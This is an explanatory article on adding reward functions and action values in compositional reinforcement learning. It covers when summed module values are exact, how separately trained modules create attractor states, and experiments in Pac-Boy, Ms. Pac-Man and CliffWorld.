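# Adding up reward functions in compositional reinforcement learning: what it assumes and when it fails

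## Rewards, values and three ways to combine them

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible over time. Compositional reinforcement learning builds one agent out of parts that each have their own reward function. Agents often have several goals at once. Simpkins (2017), in *Integrating Reinforcement Learning into a Programming Language*, gives the example of a self-driving car, which has to avoid other vehicles, keep a speed that suits the road, save fuel and shorten the trip, all at once and the whole time it is running. An obvious approach is to write one reward function per goal and add them up.

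This approach, additive composition, is exact under certain conditions. These conditions mostly hold when one designer chose all the rewards together, and tend to fail when several people wrote them without knowing about each other's work.

### The basic terms

Researchers usually describe the agent's situation as a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and a transition function, which gives the probability that taking a certain action in a certain state leads to each possible next state. Given the current state and action, the earlier history doesn't help predict what happens next. At each time step the agent observes the state, takes an action, and receives a reward, which is a single number that may be negative or zero. The reward function determines this number. A policy gives, for every state, the action to take or the probability of taking each one.

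Most definitions include the reward function in the decision process, but Simpkins prefers to separate them. The states, actions and transitions then belong to the world, while the reward function and the discount factor (explained below) belong to the agent, because two agents in the same world may differ in how much they value a state and how far ahead they look. The algorithms are the same either way, but the split is convenient for compositional agents, which have several reward functions in one world.

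An agent that took the largest reward on offer at every step would do badly in many worlds, because a small gain now can rule out a large one later. Its aim is therefore the return, the sum of all rewards from now on, with later rewards counting for less. In the notation of Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field, the return from time $t$ is

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

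where $r_t$ is the reward at time $t$ and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. The discount factor does two jobs. If it is below 1 and the rewards are bounded, it keeps the sum finite even when the interaction never ends. It also favours early reward: with $\gamma = 0.99$, Murphy calculates, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if the agent needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 if it needs 17. With $\gamma = 0$ only the immediate reward counts. One can also read $1-\gamma$ as the chance that everything stops at the next step, so that an agent with $\gamma = 0.9$ plans for roughly ten steps and an agent with $\gamma = 0.99$ for roughly a hundred.

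Because the return is a sum of rewards, multiplying every reward by the same positive number multiplies every return by that number without changing the ranking of policies. A reward function that gives 1 for success and another that gives 100 define the same task if every other reward is also 100 times as large in the second. The scale of a single reward function is therefore arbitrary, but it matters when two reward functions are added together.

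The last basic quantity is the action value, or Q-value. It is the return that the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows the policy $\pi$ from then on:

$$Q_\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\,G_t \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a\,\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ stands for the average over everything that may happen when the agent follows $\pi$. An agent with accurate action values for the best policy doesn't need to predict what its actions will lead to. It can just pick the action with the highest value in each state.

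The subscript $\pi$ shows that an action's value depends on what the agent does afterwards. The two standard learning algorithms, Sarsa and Q-learning, treat these later actions differently. Both keep a table of estimated action values and, after each step, move the entry for the last state and action a little way towards the reward just received plus $\gamma$ times the value of what comes next. Sarsa uses the value of the next action the agent really takes, so it is on-policy, meaning that it learns the value of the policy the agent is following. Q-learning is off-policy because it uses the value of the next action with the highest estimate, whether or not the agent takes it. When a single learner controls the agent, Q-learning can find the best policy even while the agent behaves poorly. But when a learner shares control with others, the agent may never take the next action that the learner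 rates highest.

### A rabbit, some food and a wolf

*Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning* (Simpkins and Isbell, 2019) uses a toy world adapted from earlier research by Sprague and Ballard. A rabbit lives on a five-by-five grid and can move north, south, east or west. The grid also contains food and a wolf. When the rabbit finds the food, it eats it, and new food appears elsewhere. When the wolf catches the rabbit, the wolf eats it, and the rabbit starts again in a new place. There is no final state, so the rabbit's two tasks, finding food and avoiding the wolf, never end.

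A programmer can write one module for each job, where a module is a part of the agent that learns from its own component reward and gives a value to each action. The FindFood module gets a positive reward when the rabbit eats and a small penalty for every step without food. The AvoidWolf module gets a penalty when the rabbit meets the wolf and a small positive reward for every other step. The rabbit can make only one move at a time, so the agent also needs an arbitrator, which uses the values from both modules to choose a single action.

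This division differs from the one in hierarchical reinforcement learning, which splits a task in time. In Simpkins's example, an agent leaving a building might first run a subroutine that finds the door of the room and then walk down the hall. The rabbit's two modules, by contrast, are both active at every step, and the best action for one can differ from the best action for the other, for instance when the food lies next to the wolf.

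The usual reason for dividing a task this way is the size of the state space. If the rabbit only had to reach a certain cell, there would be 25 states, one for each position. Adding the wolf gives 25 × 25 = 625 states, and adding the food gives 25 × 25 × 25 = 15,625, all of which a single learner has to handle. FindFood uses only the positions of the rabbit and the food, and AvoidWolf only those of the rabbit and the wolf, so each module has 625 states. With four actions per state, the two modules together store 5,000 action values, compared with 62,500 for the single learner. If the rabbit must also find a mate, which can be in any of the 25 cells, the single learner has 390,625 states, while a third module adds only 625.

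The other reason is reuse. Programmers use components written by other people and expect them to work without changes. Simpkins wanted the same for learning agents and built a programming language, AFABL, to support it. Programmers specify each module by its states, actions and rewards, and need to know little about the underlying algorithms. Someone who has written a FindFood module for a rabbit could then download an AvoidWolf module and combine the two without changing either. Modules can reduce the number of states even if one person writes all of them, but reuse also requires modules written by different people to work together.

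### Three meanings of composition

Researchers use the word "composition" for at least three procedures, and the parts have less in common in each than in the one before.

In the simplest procedure, the designer adds the rewards before learning starts. At every step the rabbit receives the sum of the food reward and the wolf reward, and a single learner learns from that number. The goals share the full state description, the discount factor, the table of values and the policy. The designer composes the task, and the agent has no separate parts. It is clear what such an agent maximises, but the learner has to learn values for all 15,625 states.

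The second procedure adds action values, and it does so while the modules are still learning. Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, give every module its own reward function and its own learning process. Each module reports its action values to the arbitrator, and the arbitrator picks the action with the largest sum. Sprague and Ballard published an equivalent method, GM-Sarsa, in the same year. Suppose that the rabbit is on the bottom row and has three moves open to it, with the following values (invented for illustration):

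| Move | FindFood | AvoidWolf | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| East | 0.8 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| North | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| West | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The rabbit goes north, although north isn't the highest-valued action in either module. If each module had passed on only its highest-valued action, the arbitrator could have chosen only east or west. Adding the values can produce a compromise because they measure how much better one action is than another.

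In this case the modules share the agent's experience. Each module observes the agent's action, the change of state that follows, and its own reward. FindFood therefore learns from experience that AvoidWolf has partly influenced. Russell and Zimdars report that the whole agent reaches the best policy for the summed reward if each module runs Sarsa, but not if each runs Q-learning. This difference comes from how values add, which the next section explains.

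FindFood's value for a step east depends on what the rabbit does afterwards, which depends partly on where the wolf is. A FindFood module that observes only the rabbit and the food has to use something like an average over the wolf's positions. A module with 625 states may therefore only approximate the value that would make the sum exact. Russell and Zimdars claim much smaller state and action spaces only for some cases.

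The third procedure combines solutions after separate training. For example, one could train FindFood on a grid without a wolf and AvoidWolf on a grid without food, stop the learning, and then put both into the same rabbit. Parr and Russell, in *Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchies of Machines*, already present a framework of partly specified programs whose component solutions a designer can recombine to solve larger problems, although their hierarchies restrict what the agent can learn to do and do not add up values. Separately trained modules share no experience, so a sum of their values makes sense only if "east" is the same action for both and the states of the new world correspond to states for which each module has learned values. Also, if AvoidWolf learned while it alone controlled the rabbit, its values describe a future in which it keeps control, which it does not do in the combined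 agent. Simpkins and Isbell allow for an intermediate arrangement in which a programmer trains the modules beforehand, holds them fixed, and lets only the arbitrator learn in the new agent.

### The reward that nobody wrote

A global reward is a single signal that scores the whole agent's behaviour and determines how its goals trade off. For the rabbit, it would determine how many meals are worth a given risk of meeting the wolf. Ordinary reinforcement learning assumes such a signal exists. The well-known reward hypothesis even holds that maximising the expected total of a single reward number can capture everything people mean by goals and purposes. Murphy comments that whether this is true depends on what one means by "goals and purposes".

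In the first procedure, the designer writes the global reward down as a sum. A modular agent also pursues a global reward, in effect, if its arbitrator picks the action with the largest sum of values. That reward is the sum of FindFood's and AvoidWolf's rewards, although the program never states it. The relative size of the two rewards determines how the rabbit trades food against safety, even if neither module's author considered the trade-off.

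Simpkins and Isbell start from this observation. They write that existing modular methods "implicitly require a global, monolithic reward signal", so a programmer cannot define one module's reward locally. In their example, a programmer has written FindFood and takes AvoidWolf, whose rewards are several times larger, from somebody else. An arbitrator that adds the modules' values will then favour AvoidWolf and almost ignore FindFood. The same can happen in the table above. If every AvoidWolf reward were ten times as large, its values would be −6, 2 and 3, the sums would be −5.2, 2.7 and 3.2, and the rabbit would go west, which is AvoidWolf's first choice. AvoidWolf would still rank the three moves in the same order and would work just as well on its own.

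The programmer can repair the sum without changing either module by weighting each one when adding. But choosing the weights requires knowing both reward functions and deciding how many meals should count as much as one death, which is the same global judgement made later.

The difficulty was easy to miss in practice. Researchers have used GM-Sarsa, or methods close to it, to schedule eye movements, control robots, plan maintenance in the petroleum industry and steer interactive stories. According to Simpkins and Isbell, a single team wrote all the modules for each project together, with comparable reward scales. These projects are good evidence that adding works when one designer controls every part, but none of them included modules written by people who had never seen each other's rewards.

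## How a sum of rewards becomes a sum of values

Adding the action values of an agent's modules gives the exact action value for the sum of their rewards, as long as every module evaluates the same policy. If each module instead learns the value of its own best policy, the sum can lead the agent to do nothing.

### One policy and one discount factor

Suppose that the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ is a weighted sum of $m$ component rewards:

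$$R(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i R_i(s,a)$$

Now fix a policy $\pi$ and let all components use the same discount factor $\gamma$. If the agent starts in state $s$ with action $a$ and follows $\pi$ from then on, the action value of the whole reward is

$$Q_\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t \sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i R_i(s_t,a_t)\right] = \sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R_i(s_t,a_t)\right] = \sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i\,Q_{i,\pi}(s,a)$$

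The middle step uses only the fact that the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, which is true even if the components are strongly correlated. The last term, $Q_{i,\pi}$, is the return from component $i$ alone when the agent follows $\pi$. MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022) prove this identity in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*.

Suppose the rabbit follows a fixed route on which it eats two steps from now and meets the wolf three steps from now. Let the reward be 1 for the meal, −1 for the wolf and 0 for every other step, with $\gamma = 0.9$. FindFood's value is $0.9^2 = 0.81$, AvoidWolf's is $-0.9^3 = -0.729$, and their sum is 0.081. A single learner that received the sum of the two rewards at each step would arrive at the same value.

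The identity holds for any policy $\pi$, whether it is optimal, random or bad. The component rewards can be complicated functions of the state, as long as they are combined by adding them. But the value of every component has to be an average over the same future behaviour, and every reward at time $t$ has to be multiplied by the same factor $\gamma^t$. If the components are discounted at different rates, the sum of their values is generally not the value of $R$ under any single discount factor.

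A fixed policy's component values don't depend on the weights, so a designer who has those values can compute the policy's value under new weights by redoing the weighted sum, without further learning. But a different policy may be best under the new weights, and the old component values don't apply to that policy.

### Why the maximum does not pass through the sum

The agent is supposed to find the best policy, and its action values, written $Q^*$, satisfy the Bellman optimality equation:

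$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\,\right]$$

Here $s'$ is the next state and $r$ the total reward for the step. The maximum selects one next action by its total value. If each module learns its own best values $Q_i^*$, each has a separate equation with a separate maximum, and different modules may select different actions. For any set of values,

$$\max_a \sum_i Q_i(s,a) \;\le\; \sum_i \max_a Q_i(s,a)$$

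and the two sides are equal only if some action is the best one for every module. In the earlier table of the rabbit's moves, the largest sum was 0.9, for going north. FindFood's highest value was 0.8 and AvoidWolf's was 0.3, which add up to 1.1. No move delivers 1.1, because FindFood's best move is east and AvoidWolf's is west.

Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (2017), work out what this does to the summed values. They call the modules advisors and the arbitrator an aggregator. If $Q^{\text{sum}}$ is the weighted sum of the modules' separately optimal values, with weights that are not negative, then

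$$Q^{\text{sum}}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[r + \gamma \sum_i w_i \max_{a'} Q_i^*(s',a')\Big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\Big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^{\text{sum}}(s',a')\Big]$$

The sum therefore tends to overestimate, especially where the best action differs between modules. An equal overestimate for every action would be harmless, but this error favours actions that postpone a choice between two goals. Such an action keeps both goals within reach, so each module's value still includes its own goal in full. Pursuing one goal means giving up the other, which lowers the other module's value.

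### Q-decomposition and GM-Sarsa

In Q-decomposition, the method of Russell and Zimdars, all modules can evaluate the same policy because they learn while the combined agent acts. When the agent arrives in a new state $s'$, the arbitrator picks the action $a'$ with the largest summed value or, now and then during training, a random action, so that the agent keeps exploring. With Sarsa, every module $i$ then uses this same $a'$, together with its own reward $r_i$ for the previous step, to update its value for the previous state and action:

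$$Q_i(s,a) \leftarrow Q_i(s,a) + \alpha\left[\,r_i + \gamma\,Q_i(s',a') - Q_i(s,a)\,\right]$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ determines how far each update moves the old estimate. If all modules use the same $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ and observe the full state, their updates add up to the Sarsa update for the summed reward. The sum of their tables changes as a single Sarsa learner's table would, so anything proved about Sarsa also applies to the sum. In particular, the agent reaches the best policy for the summed reward if it tries every action often enough and gradually stops exploring.

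The same holds for the equivalent method GM-Sarsa. "GM" stands for "greatest mass", the rule of choosing the action with the largest total.

Q-learning replaces $Q_i(s',a')$ in the update with $\max_{a'} Q_i(s',a')$. Each module may then use a different next action, and the sum of the updates contains a sum of maxima. Laroche and colleagues prove that the modules converge under any fixed arbitrator, provided that each module observes enough to predict its own next state and that its algorithm would converge when learning alone. But every module converges to the value of a policy that the agent doesn't follow. According to *Orchestrated Value Mapping for Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi and Tavakoli, 2022), Russell and Zimdars gave a counterexample in which this leads to a suboptimal policy.

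The modules don't have to learn on-policy, however. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (2019), describe three methods with a single algorithm in which only the choice of the next action $a'$ differs:

| Method | Next action used in each module's update |
|---|---|
| Separate Q-learning | The module's own highest-valued action |
| Sarsa | The action the agent takes next, including exploratory ones |
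| Decomposed reward Q-learning (drQ) | The action with the highest summed value |

In drQ every module uses the same next action, so the sum of the updates is an ordinary Q-learning update for the summed reward. The agent can therefore explore freely while its modules learn the value of the policy it would follow without exploring. Sarsa modules include the exploratory moves in the values they learn, so AvoidWolf would give a low value to a path beside the wolf partly because a random step might take the agent into the wolf.

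Juozapaitis and colleagues prove that, with values stored in tables, drQ finds the best policy and each component value converges to that component's expected return under that policy. The usual conditions for Q-learning apply, including that the agent keeps trying every action in every state. The component values need a separate proof because the usual one relies on each update shrinking the error in a regular way, and the component updates don't do this while the action with the highest summed value is still changing. Juozapaitis and colleagues show that the component updates do shrink the error in this way after a finite number of updates.

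Fatemi and Tavakoli prove convergence for a broader family of methods that includes Q-decomposition, and they require the same discount factor and learning rates for all components. They also write that a component value has no meaning outside the sum, not even as an expected return. This seems too strong for plain drQ, because Juozapaitis and colleagues proved that the value is the expected return of that component under the best overall policy. That return can be less than the component could earn if its module controlled the agent alone. If two policies tie for the best total, though, they can divide it differently among the components.

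### An agent that never moves

Laroche and colleagues use a very small decision process to illustrate how separate Q-learning fails. The agent starts in a state where it can stay for no reward, take goal 1 for a reward $r_1$, or take goal 2 for a reward $r_2$. Taking either goal ends the episode. One module receives only the reward for goal 1 and the other only the reward for goal 2.

Suppose both rewards are 1 and the discount factor is 0.9. The module for goal 1 assigns a value of 1 to taking goal 1 and 0 to taking goal 2, after which no reward for goal 1 is available. It assigns 0.9 to staying, because under its own best policy the agent would take goal 1 at the next step. The module for goal 2 assigns the same values with the goals swapped.

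| Action | Module for goal 1 | Module for goal 2 | Sum | Correct value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Take goal 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Take goal 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The agent stays, because 1.8 is the largest sum. At the next step it is in the same state with the same values, so it stays again, and it never collects anything. An agent that picked one of the three actions at random at each step would earn about 0.95 on average.

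Laroche and colleagues compare the agent to Buridan's ass, a donkey that is equally hungry and thirsty and dies because it cannot choose between food and drink. Random tie-breaking wouldn't help the agent, though, because staying has a strictly higher summed value than either goal. Learning with Sarsa would help, because a module that learns from an agent that always stays moves its value for staying towards 0. Once the sum for staying falls below 1, the agent takes a goal.

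Whether the agent stays put depends on the discount factor $\gamma$ and the relative size of the two rewards. It stays if $\gamma$ is larger than both $r_1/(r_1+r_2)$ and $r_2/(r_1+r_2)$. With equal rewards, it stays for any discount factor above one half. If the reward is 10 for goal 1 and 1 for goal 2, the threshold rises to 10/11, or about 0.91. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the agent goes to goal 1, which has a sum of 10 against 9.9 for staying. With $\gamma = 0.95$, it is stuck again.

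Laroche and colleagues call a state like this an attractor. If $s_j$ is the part of the state that module $j$ observes, a state is an attractor when

$$\max_a \sum_j w_j Q_j^*(s_j,a) \;\le\; \gamma \sum_j w_j \max_a Q_j^*(s_j,a)$$

The left side is the highest summed value among the available actions. The right side is the summed value that waiting one step would have if it gave no reward and changed nothing. An agent in an attractor would wait if it could. Even without a waiting action, it can get stuck moving among such states without ever finishing anything.

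They prove that no attractors exist if every module is monotonic, which means that

$$Q_j^*(s_j,a) \;\ge\; \gamma \max_{a'} Q_j^*(s_j,a')$$

for every state and action. No action may be worse for any module than losing one turn. The two-goal example violates this condition, since taking goal 2 is worth 0 to the module for goal 1 while a lost turn is worth 0.9. Navigation tasks generally violate it too, because a step away from a goal is worse than no step. Laroche and colleagues give resource scheduling as a case that can meet the condition, with each module responsible for the progress of one job. Even then the agent only keeps making progress, and its policy may still fall short of the best one.

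Another theorem limits the discount factor instead. If the agent can undo every move and no reward is negative, a world with $|A|$ actions has no attractors when $\gamma \le 1/(|A|-1)$. For an agent that moves in four directions, this limit is one third. Attractors do little harm if the agent cannot stay in them, so the practical limit is $1/(|A|-2)$, or one half for the same agent. Both limits are very low for most purposes. With $\gamma = 0.5$, a reward ten steps away counts for about a thousandth of its size.

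### Two other ways to train the modules

Laroche and colleagues propose two alternatives in which all modules again evaluate one policy. In the simpler one, every module learns the value of choosing actions at random. The identity for a fixed policy then applies, so the sum is exactly the value of random behaviour under the summed reward. The modules always converge, and adding them cannot create attractors. In the two-goal example, each module's value for staying falls to about 0.43. These add up to about 0.86, which is less than 1, so the agent takes a goal.

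The drawback is that these values measure how well the agent would do if all its later moves were random. A narrow path past the wolf looks dangerous because a random walker would probably stray from it, and a distant meal looks almost worthless because a random walker would rarely reach it. If the values are accurate, always choosing the action with the highest value does at least as well as moving at random, but it can be far from optimal.

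The other alternative trains each module on the arbitrator's preferred action, as drQ does. If the modules converge, the sum of their values satisfies the optimality equation for the whole task. Laroche and colleagues show that the combined updates are the same as those of a single Q-learner when every module observes the full state, but they cannot guarantee convergence otherwise. A module that observes only part of the state, such as FindFood, cannot predict the arbitrator's next action, and the arbitrator's choices also change as the other modules learn. The convergence proof for drQ doesn't cover such modules, because drQ's component values depend on the full state. A designer who gives the modules small state spaces to save memory therefore loses the guarantee.

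### Pac-Boy

Laroche and colleagues compared the three ways of training on Pac-Boy, a simplified version of the arcade game Ms. Pac-Man. The player moves through a maze with 76 positions while two ghosts move at random. Each game starts with a 50% chance of a fruit at each of 75 positions. The player earns 1 for each fruit and loses 10 for each contact with a ghost. The game ends when the player has eaten all the fruit or after 300 steps. A single table for the whole game would need about $10^{28}$ states. The modular agent instead has one module for each possible fruit position and one for each ghost. Each fruit module has 76 states, and each ghost module has 76 × 76 = 5,776. The arbitrator adds the modules' values.

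Attractors occur in this game. Suppose Pac-Boy stands next to a wall, with three fruits equally far away in the three open directions. A step towards one fruit is a step away from the other two, and walking into the wall leaves him where he is. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the values of separately trained modules sum to about 2.36 for a step towards any fruit and 2.43 for walking into the wall, so he walks into the wall indefinitely.

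Training ran for 50 rounds of 20,000 steps, and the researchers tested each agent on 80 games after every round. The highest possible average score was 37.5, and random play scored about −80. Deep Q-networks, which learn action values for the whole task with one neural network, levelled off near 20. A linear Q-learner that used the same information as the modules did worse. The modular agents did considerably better, except for the one that used separate Q-learning with $\gamma = 0.9$, which performed very badly. Separate Q-learning with $\gamma = 0.4$, below the limit of one half, scored highest, and training on the arbitrator's action with $\gamma = 0.9$ came close.

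The badly founded method plausibly succeeds for two reasons. Walking to the nearest fruit is a decent strategy in Pac-Boy, so a short horizon does little harm. The method also assigns little danger to a nearby ghost, because each ghost module is trained as if it controlled the player and could always step aside. Under the other two methods, the ghost modules' values account for moves that the modules don't control, which makes the agent more cautious than it needs to be.

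The short horizon became a weakness when the researchers added random noise to the rewards. With $\gamma = 0.4$, the value of a distant fruit is so small that the noise hides it. Training on the arbitrator's action then did better, even when its noise had 100 times the variance. A mixed agent that used separate Q-learning for the ghosts and the arbitrator's action for the fruit also did very well at high discount factors. This works because ghosts only repel the player and so don't create attractors by themselves.

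### Ms. Pac-Man

Van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017) studied the full game in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, another paper from Microsoft Maluuba. They divide the game's reward into components and give each one its own value function, or head. In the basic design, one neural network has all the heads and the agent acts on their sum. They state that the sum of separately optimal values is generally not the optimal value for the full reward. They wanted values that an agent can learn quickly and that still produce good behaviour.

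They first tried the design on a 10 × 10 grid with five fruits in ten possible places. It clearly beat a deep Q-network with the same network structure. They trained the heads in two ways, on each head's own best actions and on random behaviour, and the second gave the better result.

For Ms. Pac-Man, the researchers replaced the neural network with tables. The agent learned close to 1,800 value functions, one for each location it discovered on the game's four maps. Each measured how readily a randomly moving Ms. Pac-Man would reach that location. For every object on the screen, the agent multiplied the function for that object's location by a weight, such as 10 for a pellet and −1,000 for a ghost. When the agent simply added the results, its scores rose to about 10,000 points and then began to fall. It had trouble finishing levels because the ghost values outweighed the pellet values when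 only a few pellets were left. The researchers solved this by rescaling the total value of the point-scoring objects to between 0 and 1 and changing the ghost weight to −10.

| Player | Fixed start | Random start |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid Reward Architecture | 25,304 | 23,770 |
| Human | 15,693 | 15,375 |
| Best earlier published result | 6,673 | 2,251 |
| A3C with object positions | 2,423 | 589 |

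In the random-start test, games began at points taken from human play. The researchers trained A3C, a standard deep reinforcement learning method, on 800 million frames and their own modular agent on about 150 million. Giving one version of A3C the positions of the objects as separate inputs barely changed its score, so knowing where the objects are doesn't explain the difference between the agents' scores. But the researchers also gave the modular agent the division into objects and the weight of each kind of object. They later added a head that replayed action sequences with which the agent had already completed a level. With this head the agent reached the maximum score of 999,990, but replaying sequences this way depends on the game starting the same way every time.

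The scores show how much faster an agent can learn when the designer splits a huge problem into small ones. They are not evidence that adding separately optimal values works, because the value functions in the Ms. Pac-Man agent evaluated random behaviour, and one team had adjusted the weights until food and danger balanced.

Juozapaitis and colleagues examined the version in which each head learns from its own best action, and concluded that the resulting policy "can perform arbitrarily poorly, even with infinite training". In the two-goal example, the agent would stay where it is and collect nothing even if both goals were worth a million, so the reward it misses has no upper limit.

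The failure also appeared in an experiment. CliffWorld is a grid with cliffs, a monster, gold bars and treasure, and the episode ends when the agent reaches the treasure. The trained agent walked to the cell directly below the treasure, then kept moving right into a wall until time ran out. It did this because, after a useless step to the right, the gold component still counted gold that the agent could fetch later, and the treasure component still counted the treasure. Stepping up to the treasure would have ended the episode and prevented the agent from collecting the gold. Neural-network versions of drQ and Sarsa with the same components learned the best policy. In Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing, both learned to land safely and consistently, while the policy from separately trained heads kept getting worse.

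### Explaining and debugging agents

Researchers have since used component values, as in CliffWorld, to show an agent's designer why it prefers an action. The agent still learns one policy for one summed reward. Juozapaitis and colleagues subtract one action's component values from another's to see which components favour which action. In the rabbit's table, north beats east because AvoidWolf's value is 0.8 higher for north, while FindFood's is only 0.1 lower. For agents with many components, they look for the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages.

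MacGlashan and colleagues extend the idea to actor-critic algorithms, which keep the policy separate from the value function. These algorithms alternate between estimating the value of the current policy and using that estimate to improve the policy. Every component's value is estimated for the same current policy, so the identity for a fixed policy applies throughout training. Their method, SAC-D, adapts soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm for continuous actions such as the force in a robot's joint.

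A direct adaptation performed significantly worse than SAC, partly because of a problem similar to that of the maximum. SAC keeps two value networks and uses the lower estimate, since value estimates tend to be too high. If the algorithm takes the lower estimate separately for each component, it may combine estimates from both networks, and their sum can be lower than either network's total. SAC-D instead takes all components from the network with the lower total. MacGlashan and colleagues also added a technique for handling components that pull the network's parameters in conflicting directions. Across eight simulated control tasks, this version did slightly better than SAC overall, with a wider range of results. The method is meant for diagnosis, and MacGlashan and colleagues make no strong claim that it improves performance.

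One of their diagnostic tools measures a component's influence, which is how much the next policy improvement would change without that component. A component can have a large value but almost no influence if its value is nearly the same for every action. In a task where a two-legged robot learns to walk over obstacles, the penalty for falling had much more influence early in training than the reward for moving forward, and the robot often stood still. When the researchers started the penalty's weight at 0.01 and raised it to 1 during training, the robot made more forward progress early on.

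In Lunar Lander, the predicted value of landing went flat near the end of an episode, but the actual return didn't. The simulator waits many steps after touchdown before it gives the landing reward, and meanwhile the agent's observations don't change. The designers added the time since the craft stopped moving to the observations, and the predictions improved.

Fatemi and Tavakoli use components to handle rewards of very different sizes. In Ms. Pac-Man, a pellet is worth 10 points and a banana 5,000. They suggest dividing rewards into channels by size, scaling each channel to between 0 and 1 for learning, and using weights to restore the original sizes when adding the channels together. But a weight of 100 also multiplies the channel's errors by 100, so a small error in estimating large rewards can hide the small rewards entirely.

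## Combining solutions that were trained separately

Modules trained separately don't evaluate the combined agent's policy, so the sum of their values is generally not exact. Reusing their solutions would still save a lot of work, because ten component tasks can be combined in 1,023 ways and a designer would need to train only ten solutions. Some methods for combining solutions are exact for a narrow class of tasks, while others apply widely but only limit the error.

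### Two goals in a corridor

Suppose that an agent stands in the middle of a corridor of nine cells, four steps from either end. One task gives a reward of 1 for reaching the left end, and the other gives 1 for reaching the right end. Reaching either end finishes the episode, and the discount factor is 0.9. A designer has the best action values for each task and adds them to get values for the summed reward:

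| Step | Left-end task | Right-end task | Sum | Correct value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.73 | 0.59 | 1.32 | 0.73 |
| Right | 0.59 | 0.73 | 1.32 | 0.73 |

The sum counts both rewards, although the agent can collect only one. This does no harm in the middle, but in the cell next to the left end, stepping into the end has a sum of 1, while turning back has a sum of 0.81 + 0.53 = 1.34. The agent therefore turns back and is caught in an attractor.

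Now suppose both tasks reward reaching the left end. A step left from the middle is worth 0.73 in each task, and the agent will get exactly the sum, 1.46.

Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2023), in *Bounding the Optimal Value Function in Compositional Reinforcement Learning*, prove the general inequality behind both cases. If $Q^*$ is the best action value for the weighted sum of the component rewards, then for any positive weights

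$$Q^*(s,a) \;\le\; \sum_i w_i\,Q_i^*(s,a)$$

This also follows from the identity for a fixed policy. The best policy for the combined task gets some return from each component, and that return cannot exceed what the component's own best policy gets. The optimal value of the combined task equals the sum of the components' optimal values only if one policy is best for every component, as when both goals lie at the same end.

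The tasks must share their states, actions, transitions and discount factor. The transitions may be random, and the rewards may be any bounded functions. Adamczyk and colleagues also limit how far the sum can lie above the correct value. Their limit is the best value of an auxiliary task in the same world. For a weighted sum, the reward in this auxiliary task works out as

$$\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i w_i \max_{a'} Q_i^*(s',a') \;-\; \max_{a'} \sum_i w_i Q_i^*(s',a')\Big]$$

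This is the discounted gap between the sum of the maxima and the maximum of the sum. The error therefore can't exceed the largest discounted total of such gaps that the agent could encounter. Computing this limit on the error means solving another learning problem, but the upper bound on the combined task's value requires no further learning once the component values are known. A designer can use that bound to cap the value estimates of an agent learning the combined task.

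### Averaging soft values

In standard reinforcement learning, the best policy for a task usually picks a single action in each state, so the best policies for two tasks either pick the same action there or have no action in common. Entropy-regularised reinforcement learning produces policies that can partly overlap. It adds a bonus to the reward for entropy, which measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the actions. The best policy then chooses each action with probability proportional to $\exp(Q(s,a)/\tau)$. The temperature $\tau$ sets the size of the bonus, and $Q$, often called a soft value, includes the bonuses the agent expects to receive later.

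*Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Haarnoja, Pong and colleagues, 2018) averages the soft values of separately solved tasks to estimate the soft values of the task whose reward is the average of their rewards. With two tasks, the new policy's probability for each action is the square root of the product of the two old policies' probabilities, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. An action is therefore likely only if neither old policy gives it a probability near zero.

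As in the corridor, the average $Q_{\text{avg}}$ is never below the correct value. Haarnoja and colleagues also prove a limit on the other side:

$$Q_{\text{avg}}(s,a) \;\ge\; Q^*(s,a) \;\ge\; Q_{\text{avg}}(s,a) - C(s,a)$$

$$C(s,a) = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\Big[D(s') + \max_{a'} C(s',a')\Big]$$

Here $D(s)$ is the Rényi divergence of order one half, which measures how much the two policies differ in state $s$. With a finite number of actions, it equals $-2\log\sum_a\sqrt{\pi_1(a|s)\,\pi_2(a|s)}$. If one policy goes left 60% of the time and the other goes right 60% of the time, $D$ is about 0.04. If both percentages are 90%, $D$ is about 1.0, and at 99% it is about 3.2. $D$ is infinite if the two policies always take different actions.

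The equation for $C$ has the form of a Bellman equation with disagreement in place of reward, so $C$ is the total disagreement that an adversary could collect by steering the agent to the states where the two policies differ most. A second theorem shows that the return the agent loses by following the averaged values is at most the discounted total of $C$ along the states it visits. The proofs cover two tasks at a temperature of 1, and Haarnoja and colleagues describe the extension to more tasks and other temperatures as straightforward. They also expect the bound to be quite loose.

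The tasks must again share states, actions, transitions and discount factor, and they must also share the temperature, which fixes a unit for the rewards. The entropy bonus doesn't grow with the reward, so multiplying one task's rewards by ten makes its best policy far less random, even before anyone combines the tasks.

### Pushing and stacking

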